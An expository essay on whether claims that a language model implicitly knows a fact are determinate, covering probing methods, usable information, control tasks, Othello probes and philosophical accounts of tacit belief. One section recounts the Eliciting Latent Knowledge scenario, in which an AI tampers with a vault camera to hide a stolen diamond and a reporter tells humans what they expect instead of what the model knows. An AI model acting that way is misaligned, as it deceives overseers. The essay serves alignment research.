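# Is there a fact about what a language model implicitly knows? How latent knowledge claims depend on the method of reading the model

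## What it means to say a language model knows something it does not say

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. People mostly judge what a model knows from its answers to questions. Researchers also examine its internal computations, and they often make latent knowledge claims, which are claims that a model knows a proposition its ordinary output does not express. The usual evidence is that a small classifier, trained on numbers the model computes while processing text, picks out the right answer in cases where the model's own reply is wrong.

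*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives two practical reasons to care about claims about latent knowledge. Knowledge that a model stores but does not use could improve its answers if developers learned to bring it out, and could do harm if it surfaced unexpectedly, for instance by revealing sensitive information. But a latent knowledge claim may not be simply true or false, because two researchers can examine the same model in different, reasonable ways and reach opposite conclusions. A claim is determinate if it has the same truth value under every acceptable method.

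Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney", but a classifier that reads the model's internal states gives "Canberra" the higher score. Does the model know that the answer is Canberra? The case is artificial, because current models rarely miss such questions. In *From Parameters to Answers* (2026), two of three models correctly answered all 196 questions in a test on capital cities, and the third answered 195. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) shows a model with only half a billion parameters correctly answering "Canberra". The confusion does still occur, as in a transcript in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lists Australian cities while working out where the Sydney Opera House is and calls Sydney "the capital".

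### From text to hidden states to an answer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a kind of neural network. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a second step, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the computation as a running total:

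hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

A hidden state is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. A model with 32 layers that reads a ten-token question produces 320 hidden states, and any of them might be relevant to what the model knows about Australia.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. A decoding rule picks a token, the model appends it to the text, and the process repeats. In the example, "Sydney" gets a higher probability than the first token of "Canberra". The architecture has no separate store of beliefs to compare with the reply, so anyone who claims that the model knows the correct answer has to choose a method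 of checking.

### Readouts

A readout is any procedure for judging what a model knows. The simplest is sampling, which means having the model answer one or more times and reading what it writes. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a single reply is weak evidence. The reply can change with the wording of the question, and choosing the most likely token at each step can produce an answer that is less probable as a whole than another possible answer.

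A researcher can instead supply the candidate answers and have the model score them. The obvious score is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Longer answers multiply more probabilities, which tends to lower their scores, so some researchers normalise for length by taking the geometric mean. In an invented example, "Sydney" is one token with probability 0.5, and "Canberra" is two tokens with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9. "Canberra" then scores 0.36 by the product, below "Sydney", but 0.6 by the geometric mean, above it. The two methods rank the answers differently even though both use only the model's output probabilities. Another method shows the model a question with a proposed answer and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score.

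A linear probe is a small classifier that works on hidden states. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. To build one, a researcher collects many questions with right and wrong answers, records the hidden states, and fits the weights so that right answers score high. In the example, the researcher then compares the score for the Australian question followed by "Canberra" with the score for the same question followed by "Sydney".

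The logit lens requires no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from an earlier layer to find the token the model would favour if its computation stopped there. For example, "Canberra" might be the top token at layer 20 but rank below "Sydney" by layer 32. Barez and colleagues note that middle layers may hold information in a format that the unembedding matrix is not suited to decode. A later variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer.

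Finally, a second language model can describe hidden states in words. One approach trains the describer on hidden states paired with questions and known answers. Another, the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, trains one model to describe a hidden state and another to rebuild the hidden state from that description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that these descriptions contain fabricated claims about the text the original model was given. Barez and colleagues add that a describer may reconstruct the original text and infer its answer from that. A describer that reconstructs "capital of Australia" could supply "Canberra" from its own knowledge, in which case the answer would be evidence of what the describer knows.

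Without further tests, reading information from a model's hidden states does not show that the model uses it. A hidden state may contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A failed readout is just as hard to interpret, since a probe may miss information that a more flexible classifier would recover.

### What the claim leaves open

The claim "It knows the answer is Canberra" leaves out several choices that could reverse the verdict. One is the readout family, the set of functions allowed as readouts. If every linear classifier fails to favour "Canberra" and a small neural network succeeds, someone has to decide whether the network read the answer from the hidden state or computed it from other information there.

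The readout's training data matter too. Gekhman and colleagues require that a probe not be trained on the fact it is used to test, since otherwise the probe itself might supply the knowledge. The contrast between training examples also affects what a probe detects. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers, and separately the difference between hidden states for right answers and for no answer. They concluded that the second comparison mostly picked up the presence of an answer, correct or not. They also found that directions from school science questions and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, were close to perpendicular in two small models, with a cosine similarity below 0.15. "What is the capital of Australia?" could belong to either set, because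 the answer is a textbook fact and "Sydney" is a popular misconception. A probe trained on one set might favour "Canberra" while a probe trained on the other did not.

The numbers a probe reads also depend on the layer and the token position, so a probe on the word "Australia" reads different numbers from one on the final token. Armstrong and colleagues used the final token of each question and answer, and across five models their method worked best between 56 and 70 percent of the way through the layers. The hidden states also change with the prompt, whether it is a bare question, a multiple-choice quiz or a message from a user who insists that Sydney is the capital.

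The last choice is the output baseline, the measure of what the model says that researchers compare with its hidden states. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counts a model as having latent knowledge of a term's identifier if at least one of 50 sampled answers is correct. By that standard, a model that answers "Sydney" 49 times and "Canberra" once has latent knowledge of Australia's capital, which can be established without a probe. If the baseline instead counts all 50 samples as what the model says, the same model has already expressed the answer, so its knowledge isn't hidden.

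### Three kinds of dependence on a readout

Suppose that one probe points to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia and another, equally careful, points to "Sydney". One explanation is that one of the probes is wrong, just as two thermometers can give different readings in a room that has a single temperature. On this view, the model either knows that the capital is Canberra or does not, and researchers need better controls and more data to find the faulty probe. Claims about latent knowledge would be either true or false, though sometimes hard to check.

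Both probes may also be right, if the claim has an unstated parameter. The philosopher Paul Boghossian gives the example of motion, which Galileo discovered is relative to a frame of reference. A seated passenger on a train is moving relative to the platform and at rest relative to the carriage, and these statements don't conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends asking of any relativist thesis what is relative and to what. Here, knowledge would be relative to a readout. The model would know that Australia's capital is Canberra relative to linear probes on layer 20, but not relative to its most likely reply. Each of these claims could be definitely true or false. Without a specified readout, the claim that the model knows the capital would be incomplete, and arguing over it would be like arguing over whether the passenger is really moving.

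The remaining possibility is that there is no fact for the probes to get right. The best-known precedent for this view is W. V. O. Quine's thesis about translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* summarises it: a sentence always has alternative translations, and nothing objective in the world decides between them. According to *Measuring the Mental*, Donald Davidson extended the idea from language to all mental states. In the example, one interpreter might say the model believes that Canberra is the capital but habitually repeats common errors. Another might say it believes that Sydney is the capital but strongly associates Australia with Canberra. If both accounts fit everything the model does and computes, no experiment could separate them. Naming a readout would yield a true statement about the readout, such as "this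 probe scores Canberra higher", but not about what the model knows.

There may be a fact about part of what a model believes but not about the rest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes someone who arrives at the office without a keycard and says it is at home. That person may never have had a belief as specific as whether it is in the bedroom. Similarly, a language model might definitely connect Canberra with the government of Australia, while there is no fact about whether it takes Canberra to be the capital in the full sense. The paper also observes that models readily assert one thing and then its opposite, and that if a model takes no actions, it is not obvious what evidence should decide which assertion it believes.

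### Where the knowledge would be, and what it would be about

Some disagreements between readouts disappear once the claim is clearer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates dispositional attitudes from occurrent, or active, ones. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, though the belief is not active. In a neural network, Chalmers places dispositional states in the weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same from one question to the next. He places active states in the activations, which include the hidden states and which the model computes afresh for each text. A model could therefore have the fact about Canberra in its weights while none of its hidden states carries that fact on a particular prompt. Conversely, a researcher might give the model the question together with the word "Canberra"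 and probe the resulting activations. High scores would suggest that the model recognises the answer when it is supplied, but the model may still fail to recall it unprompted.

Chalmers avoids the dispute over whether belief requires a mind by allowing looser counterparts of belief and desire that even simple devices can have. A thermostat, for example, plausibly represents the current temperature whether or not it has a mental life. "Knows" can have a similarly modest sense when applied to a language model.

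The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* applies a distinction from the philosophy of cognitive science to neural networks, between a representation's vehicle and its content. On a map, the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the example, the vehicle might be a direction in the space of hidden states at layer 20, and the content would be that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Finding the vehicle does not establish what its content is. The same direction might instead track that "Canberra" often appears near "capital of Australia", or that a quiz marker would accept the answer. A probe trained on right and wrong answers cannot distinguish these possibilities if they coincide in its training examples.

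A system may also have implicit content, which we attribute to it even though no distinct stored or active representation carries that content. Content is explicit when such a representation does carry it. Few people have ever had the thought that Canberra is not in Brazil, yet it seems wrong to say that they do not know it.

### The origin of "latent knowledge" and four views of it

The phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault by choosing complicated sequences of actions. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence. Some sequences tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond after the diamond has gone. To forecast this false picture correctly,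 the predictor must have registered the tampering, so it "knows" (the quotation marks are theirs) something that a person watching the video cannot see. They want to train a reporter, an added component that answers questions from the predictor's internal computation. But a reporter that says what a human viewer would conclude does just as well in training as one that translates what the predictor has worked out. When the Center announced the work in *ARC's first technical report*, it described the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on training honest reporters by feedback on their behaviour in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They note that the 2021 report never specifies for whom the knowledge is latent, and they take it to be the questioner. "Latent" originally referred, then,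 to what the human cannot observe, whereas in the Canberra case the human may know the answer and the doubt is about the model.

In the abstract of a talk on the report, Christiano argued that eliciting knowledge would be valuable even if it worked only in straightforward cases, "where there is little doubt about what the model knows". Four positions differ over what makes a latent knowledge claim true when there is doubt:

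- Every such claim is relative to a readout family, and it concerns how much information that family can use.
- A model implicitly knows whatever it can derive quickly from what it explicitly represents.
- A model knows what its own later computation uses, which researchers can test by changing a hidden state and observing whether the answer changes as predicted.
- A model believes whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour as a whole ascribes to it, so no single hidden state or probe can settle the matter.

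## The view that every such claim is relative to a readout

"The model knows that Canberra is the capital" may be short for "a particular family of readouts can recover the answer from the model's hidden states". *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge*, a page on the personal website Oliver's Notes, explains the phrase this way and adds that the model's output does not express the answer. Some researchers already word their findings similarly. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025), which probes language models for features of optimisation problems, interprets a good probe score as evidence that a feature is decodable "under the chosen probe family".

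### Unlimited readouts

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a statement is equally likely to be true or false, its truth value has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains for an observer who has X and can do any calculation with it. By the data-processing inequality, processing X cannot increase its mutual information with Y. A language model computes its hidden states from the input text using fixed weights, so a hidden state cannot hold more information about any property than the text does. This is true even for facts about the world, although nothing in the text "The capital of Australia is Canberra" shows that it is true. Mutual information assumes an observer who has the best rule for getting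 from texts to truth values, and who therefore already knows the geography.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to grammar in BERT, a language model from 2018. They assumed that BERT never gives two different sentences the same hidden states, so some function can recover each sentence from its hidden states. Computing the hidden states from the sentence cannot add information about grammar, and neither can recovering the sentence from them, so both contain exactly the same amount. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, on this measure, it makes no sense to search hidden states for syntax, because researchers already know the answer.

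Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of the assumption for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final hidden states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has zero probability of hitting. They give an example of weights for which the two prompts have different states, so the function is not zero everywhere, and they show that training does not move the weights into that set. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with matching states. Their algorithm reconstructs a prompt from its hidden states one token at a time, trying vocabulary items until the state matches.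 *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) identifies efficiency as the remaining difficulty, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to output probabilities.

The theorem also covers untrained models with random weights. An unlimited readout could recover the prompt "The capital of Australia is Canberra" from such a model's hidden state and check it against an atlas. If that counted as reading knowledge from the model, an untrained network would know every capital city. The contrast between hidden states and output would also disappear, because both determine the prompt. A latent knowledge claim is therefore only worth making if it limits the readout.

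Pimentel and colleagues concluded instead that researchers should use the most powerful probe available. Any probe's average loss overestimates the uncertainty that remains given the hidden state, so the best-performing probe gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. On this account, they saw no difference between a probe that learns a task and a hidden state that encodes it. They trained 50 neural-network probes for each estimate, in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. BERT's hidden states reduced it to 0.23 bits, and fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context, reduced it to 0.39 bits.

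In six of the eleven languages, however, BERT scored slightly lower than fastText. In theory this is impossible, because a hidden state that determines the whole sentence also determines the word. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to the difficulty of learning the right functions from limited data. They had set out to measure something independent of the readout, but even they had measured what certain probes could learn from certain datasets. They ended by asking researchers to define ease of extraction.

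### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed such a definition a few months earlier. Their example is an intercepted message in code. In Shannon's theory the encrypted message has as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. For anyone who cannot break the code it is useless. So they define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of functions that an observer may use:

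I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected log loss that any function in V achieves when it predicts Y from X. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the function assigned to the true value. A function that assigned the true value a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, and one that was certain and correct has a loss of zero. H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest expected loss without X. Usable information, or V-information, is H_V(Y|∅) minus H_V(Y|X). It cannot be negative, because the definition requires that V let the observer ignore X. If V contains every function, usable information equals mutual information.

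An invented example shows how much can depend on V. A hidden state has two coordinates, a and b, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. A proposition p is true when their product is 1, which happens for (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Without the hidden state, the best prediction is to give p a probability of one half each time, which gives a log loss of 1 bit.

A linear readout computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c and converts it into a probability that p is true. The weighted terms cancel across the two true cases and also across the two false cases, so the average score is c for both pairs. Because log loss is convex in the score, spreading scores around their average never lowers the expected loss. The best linear readout therefore gives all four cases the same score. Its loss is 1 bit, so its usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A readout that can multiply a and b can compute ab, which is 1 when p is true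 and −1 when p is false. It can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit of usable information.

The result also depends on the scoring rule. A linear readout that outputs "true" only for (1, 1) is right in three cases out of four, yet linear readouts have 0 bits of usable information. Any linear score that gets those three cases right is more confident in its wrong answer for (−1, −1) than in any of its correct answers, and log loss penalizes confident errors heavily.

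Now suppose the model's next layer multiplies a by b and stores the result as a third coordinate. A linear readout of that layer recovers the full bit. Mutual information has not changed, since a and b already determined p, but usable information for linear readouts has risen from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information. It gives researchers a reason to compare layers that would all be equal under the data-processing argument. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the same distinction to compare neural networks. A representation can carry high total information about a property, but in such a non-linear form that little of it is usable.

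Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea beyond probes in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider an observer with limited computing power and separate what looks random to it from the structure it can learn. They call the amount of learnable structure epiplexity. Their motivating case is AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm have short descriptions, so under classical theory the finished program contains almost no information. Finzi and colleagues treat this as a fault in the classical measure. On their account, too, the same object can look random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power.

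Usable information is an average over many cases, whereas "the model knows that Canberra is the capital" is a claim about one case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which describes usable information as an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information", also uses a single-case version called pointwise V-information. It compares the probabilities that two trained predictors, one given the input and one not, assign to the true answer. If the predictor without the hidden state gives "Canberra is correct" a probability of 0.5 and a probe of the hidden state gives it 0.9, the pointwise value is log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. If the probe gives it only 0.2, the value is about −1.3 bits, which means the prediction was better without the hidden state. Because both predictors are trained, the value for a single case depends on the other cases in the training set as well as on the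 family of predictors.

### Separating the probe's work from the model's

Even a simple probe can learn a lot from its training examples, so restricting the family of probes does not settle whether a correct prediction is due to the model or the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability directly. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

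In Hewitt and Liang's tests on ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2 percent on random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A neural network with one hidden layer was about as accurate on real tags (97.3 percent), but it scored 92.8 percent on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Which ELMo layer seems to represent parts of speech better also depends on the measure used. The linear probe was more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

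Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity penalises probes for memorising, although memory is part of knowing a language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48 percent on random tags. That score made the probe look unselective, but another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random tags must come from the probe alone.

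Control tasks remain in use, and Barez and colleagues include them in their survey. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a version that tests a more specific alternative explanation. It trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it into the model's computation. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label but breaks the labels' other links to the states. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

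*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes the probe's complexity in the score instead of subtracting a second score. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, but Bob needs the probe too. Alice can send its weights, in which case a more complicated probe takes more bits. Or she can send the labels in batches while both of them train the same probe on the labels sent so far, in which case a probe that needs many examples makes the message longer. The total length of the message measures both how good the predictions are and how much effort they take.

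Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a larger probe. The code lengths below, in thousands of bits, are for the method that sends the weights.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

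At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but its message for the random tags was more than 60 percent longer. Across ten settings of the probe's size and depth at this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, while the message was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Judging by message length therefore makes the verdict less sensitive to details of the probe. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses description-length probes.

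*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) takes a related approach and bounds how much the probe can contribute. If the probe's trainable weights can store at most P bits and there are N examples, the advantage over guessing that it could achieve by itself shrinks in proportion to the square root of P/N. High accuracy on a large enough dataset therefore can't come from the probe alone. The bound works well against memorised labels but less well against short rules. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the text, a small probe can learn it from any hidden state that preserves the text.

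Another way to isolate the model's contribution is to give the probe the obvious information directly. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train one probe on a baseline, such as the word's fixed vector, and another on the baseline together with the hidden state. The second probe's improvement over the first estimates how much usable information the hidden state adds. The older practice was to probe the baseline and the hidden state separately and subtract, which penalizes a layer for dropping information that the baseline still supplies. For parts of speech in ELMo, separate probing gave 0.20 bits at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between layers was therefore information already present in the word itself.

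Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, ask what the probe could have learned had the world worked differently. They trained a language model on programs that move a robot around a grid. Each training text showed the starting grid, the program and the final grid, but not the grids in between. The probes had to recover facts about those intermediate grids, such as the robot's position. As a control, Jin and Rinard permuted the meanings of three commands, so that "turn right" might turn the robot left, and trained new probes to recover the states that would have resulted. The permuted world is just as hard for a probe to learn, so if the original probes do better than the new ones, the language model must have learned something about the real world.

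For steps at which no training program had ended, probes with one and two hidden layers scored about 52 and 58 percent, but only 4 and 7 points remained after the subtraction. For steps that training had shown as endpoints, the raw scores were lower, at about 48 and 51 percent, but 12 and 15 points remained, so the raw scores had ranked the two kinds of step in the wrong order. Jin and Rinard also argue that complex probes are legitimate here, because a positive difference for any one probe shows that the model contributed. The conclusion would then depend on the permuted world instead of the choice of probe family. When they only exchanged left and right turns, the difference fell to around zero, because the resulting states were too similar to the real ones. A suitable alternative may not exist outside invented worlds, a problem they illustrate by asking what text would look like if "dog"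 were an adverb.

### The Othello board

Work on the board game Othello is a real case in which the verdict changed with the readout. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small transformer, later called OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a board. The paper then used probes to read from the model's hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did much better than linear ones, which suggested that the model represents the board non-linearly.

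Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The best results across layers were:

| Readout | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most common state of the square | 61.8 |
| Linear probe, black / white / empty | 75.0 |
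| Non-linear probe, black / white / empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe, mine / yours / empty | 99.6 |

This is the product example in a real network. If black is 1 and white is −1, both for a disc's colour and for the player to move, then the disc is "mine" when the product of the two numbers is 1. The colour is likewise the product of the disc's owner (1 for "mine", −1 for "yours") and the player to move, so a linear readout that can find both still cannot multiply them to get the colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains that the model would track ownership because whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are one's own. Nanda and colleagues also added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden states to flip a disc, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The average number of errors relative to that board fell from 2.72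 to 0.10. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and matched their internal features to the board without supervision, with up to 99 percent accuracy.

A relativist can say that OthelloGPT knows a given square is black relative to non-linear probes but not relative to linear ones, and that both statements were true all along. But the history reads more naturally as a correction. Researchers first thought that the model represented the board non-linearly, then found a simpler description that predicted the effects of changing the representation. They found it by using linear probes to look for a different property, so a claim relative to "linear probes" is still incomplete until it specifies which labels the probes predict. Nanda and colleagues doubt that there is always a best choice, and write that what counts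 as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". They imagine a physics model with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. One researcher could call this a non-linear representation of distance, while another could call it a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law of gravity.

### A waterfall that plays chess

Philosophers have argued over an extreme form of this relativity. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Scott Aaronson, 2011) sets out and attacks the waterfall argument, according to which any large enough physical system performs any computation under some description. A waterfall takes each of n starting states to a different final state. An observer can number the starting states from 1 to n and pick any rule that rearranges those numbers, including one that encodes good chess moves. The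 observer then gives each final state the number that the rule assigns to its starting state. Under these labels the waterfall follows the rule, so on this argument it plays chess. The philosopher John Searle and others concluded that what a system computes is always relative to an observer.

Aaronson replies that to use the waterfall, a player would need an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into a starting state of the water, and another for reading a good move off the final state. Any procedure that worked would almost certainly be solving the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that consults a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that needs similar time and memory. If he is right, the waterfall does not help with the chess, and this is true no matter who is looking. Complexity theorists follow a similar rule when they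 show that one problem is at least as hard as another by translating between them. The translation must use weaker methods than the problems require, because otherwise it could ignore one problem and solve the other directly.

The readout that recovers the input text and consults an atlas fails this test, because it would do just as well with the text alone. In the product example, if the input already contained a and b, a readout that multiplies them does the whole computation, and the network gets no credit for p. But if the network had to work out a and b from a long passage, the multiplication is a small part of the computation. Conditional probing, with the input as the baseline, can serve as a practical version of the test, as can Gekhman and colleagues' rule against training a probe on the fact it tests.

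This still leaves a choice of format. Aaronson notes that every computational problem comes with a convention for writing down its inputs and outputs. For example, factoring would be trivial if people wrote whole numbers as lists of their prime factors. He relies on a judgement about which encodings are reasonable. That judgement is easy for a waterfall, but it may be the very thing researchers disagree about when they study a hidden state with thousands of coordinates.

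### Choosing the family

A claim can be relative to a readout and still be objective. Two laboratories that fix the same model, layer, family and distribution of examples are estimating the same number, and Xu and colleagues prove that for suitably simple families the estimate converges on that number as the sample grows. Usable information is like velocity in being relative but measurable. Physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another if they know how the frames move, but there is no such conversion for usable information between families. The result for linear probes does set a minimum for any larger family that includes them, as long as both families can express the same predictions without the hidden state. In the product example, that minimum was 0 bits, while the larger family recovered all the information.

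Defenders of the relative view also need to explain how usable information relates to knowledge. In a further experiment, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced the weights above them with random ones. Sending the part-of-speech labels took 483 thousand bits using the word vectors alone, 273 thousand using a random layer and 209 thousand using the first trained layer. Random mixing of neighbouring words had therefore made parts of speech much easier to read, though the random layers had learned nothing. This makes "a probe can read p" too weak a definition of "the model knows p". The definition would also need a comparison with an untrained network, and a threshold, because usable information comes in degrees while the ordinary claim that a model knows something is either true or false.

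The hardest requirement is to justify the choice of probe family. Hewitt and colleagues regard the family as a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. They say researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory, and they deliberately avoid naming a correct one. Most researchers choose linear probes because they take little compute to train, have less room to learn the task themselves, and yield a direction that can be added to a hidden state. The architecture provides another reason, since each layer begins by multiplying hidden states by matrices, which is a linear operation. But the layer then applies non-linear steps, so it can use a product of features that every linear probe misses. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) observes that a representation can affect behaviour even if no tested probe decodes it. Conversely, a probe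 may read information that the model never uses, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses.

The purpose of the question sometimes determines which family of readouts to consider. A developer who worries that outsiders could extract sensitive information from a model's hidden states should test the methods that outsiders are likely to have, since failing to extract it with linear probes alone would not show that it is safe. But this measures risk, and the result changes when outsiders get better tools, even if the model stays the same. Someone who thinks that knowledge belongs to the model will want a limit that comes from the model or from the nature of knowledge. Aaronson's rule excludes readouts that do all the computation themselves, but it does not choose among the weaker ones. Two limits that might do so are allowing only readouts that finish within a small, fixed number of steps,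 or allowing only the functions that the model's own later layers compute.

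## The view that implicit knowledge is what can be derived quickly

Philosophers proposed a limit on the number of steps long before anyone trained a probe, in response to a puzzle about how much a person can believe. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel illustrates the puzzle with Cynthia, who has four bottles of beer in her fridge. Cynthia would agree at once that there are fewer than five bottles, fewer than six, and fewer than a million. She would be surprised to find any of this false, and she relies on it when she acts. So she seems to have infinitely many beliefs about her beer, but she can't store a separate representation for each.

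Philosophers who think of beliefs as stored representations, such as Hartry Field and William Lycan, noticed the problem in the 1970s and 1980s. The usual reply is that only core beliefs are stored, and that the believer can swiftly derive other, tacit beliefs from them. If Cynthia stores the belief that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, she tacitly believes that there are fewer than five. If she also knows that Lucky Lager is cheap, she tacitly believes that there is cheap beer in the fridge. On this view, a language model that stored only the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia could also know that Sydney is not. It would know whatever it could quickly derive from what it represented explicitly, whether or not its output expressed it.

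### Schwitzgebel's objections

Schwitzgebel thinks this reply causes more trouble than it removes, partly because it makes stored beliefs rare. Suppose beliefs about the beer vary in nine respects, such as location, brand and price, with ten possible values for each. That gives a billion closely related beliefs, and storing even 1 percent would take ten million representations for one minor set of facts. Defenders of stored beliefs began by saying that believing something normally means having a representation of it, but on the revised account this is true of only a tiny share of beliefs.

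The quick-derivation view also counts too much as implicit knowledge. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can soon work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But Schwitzgebel argues that most people don't believe this about 112 until they do the sum, and are only disposed to believe it before then. Contradictions make the problem worse. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction by a short proof, so on this view a person with two conflicting core beliefs would arguably believe everything. A language model trained on texts that disagree about Australia's capital might be in the same position.

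Schwitzgebel also doubts that any realistic experiment could tell whether a belief is stored or derived. Cynthia might store the belief that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge and derive the belief that there is beer, or she might store both. A difference in response times might come from processing the words. Researchers are better placed with a language model because they can record every hidden state, but they would still need to know what a stored belief looks like in a network before they could tell which beliefs are stored.

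### What makes information explicit

Daniel Dennett drew a related distinction in his 1983 paper "Styles of Mental Representation". A system represents information explicitly if it contains a physical structure with that meaning, such as a sentence in some code, and can read that structure. It represents information implicitly if the information follows logically from what it represents explicitly. Euclid's axioms implicitly contain every theorem of his geometry, including theorems that a given machine could never prove. Dennett called the theorems that the machine can prove "potentially explicit". His third style, tacit representation, is know-how built into the way a system works. A pocket calculator can add 2 and 3 without storing a statement that 2 + 3 = 5. Cynthia's "tacit" beliefs are therefore closer to Dennett's potentially explicit information, with a time limit added.

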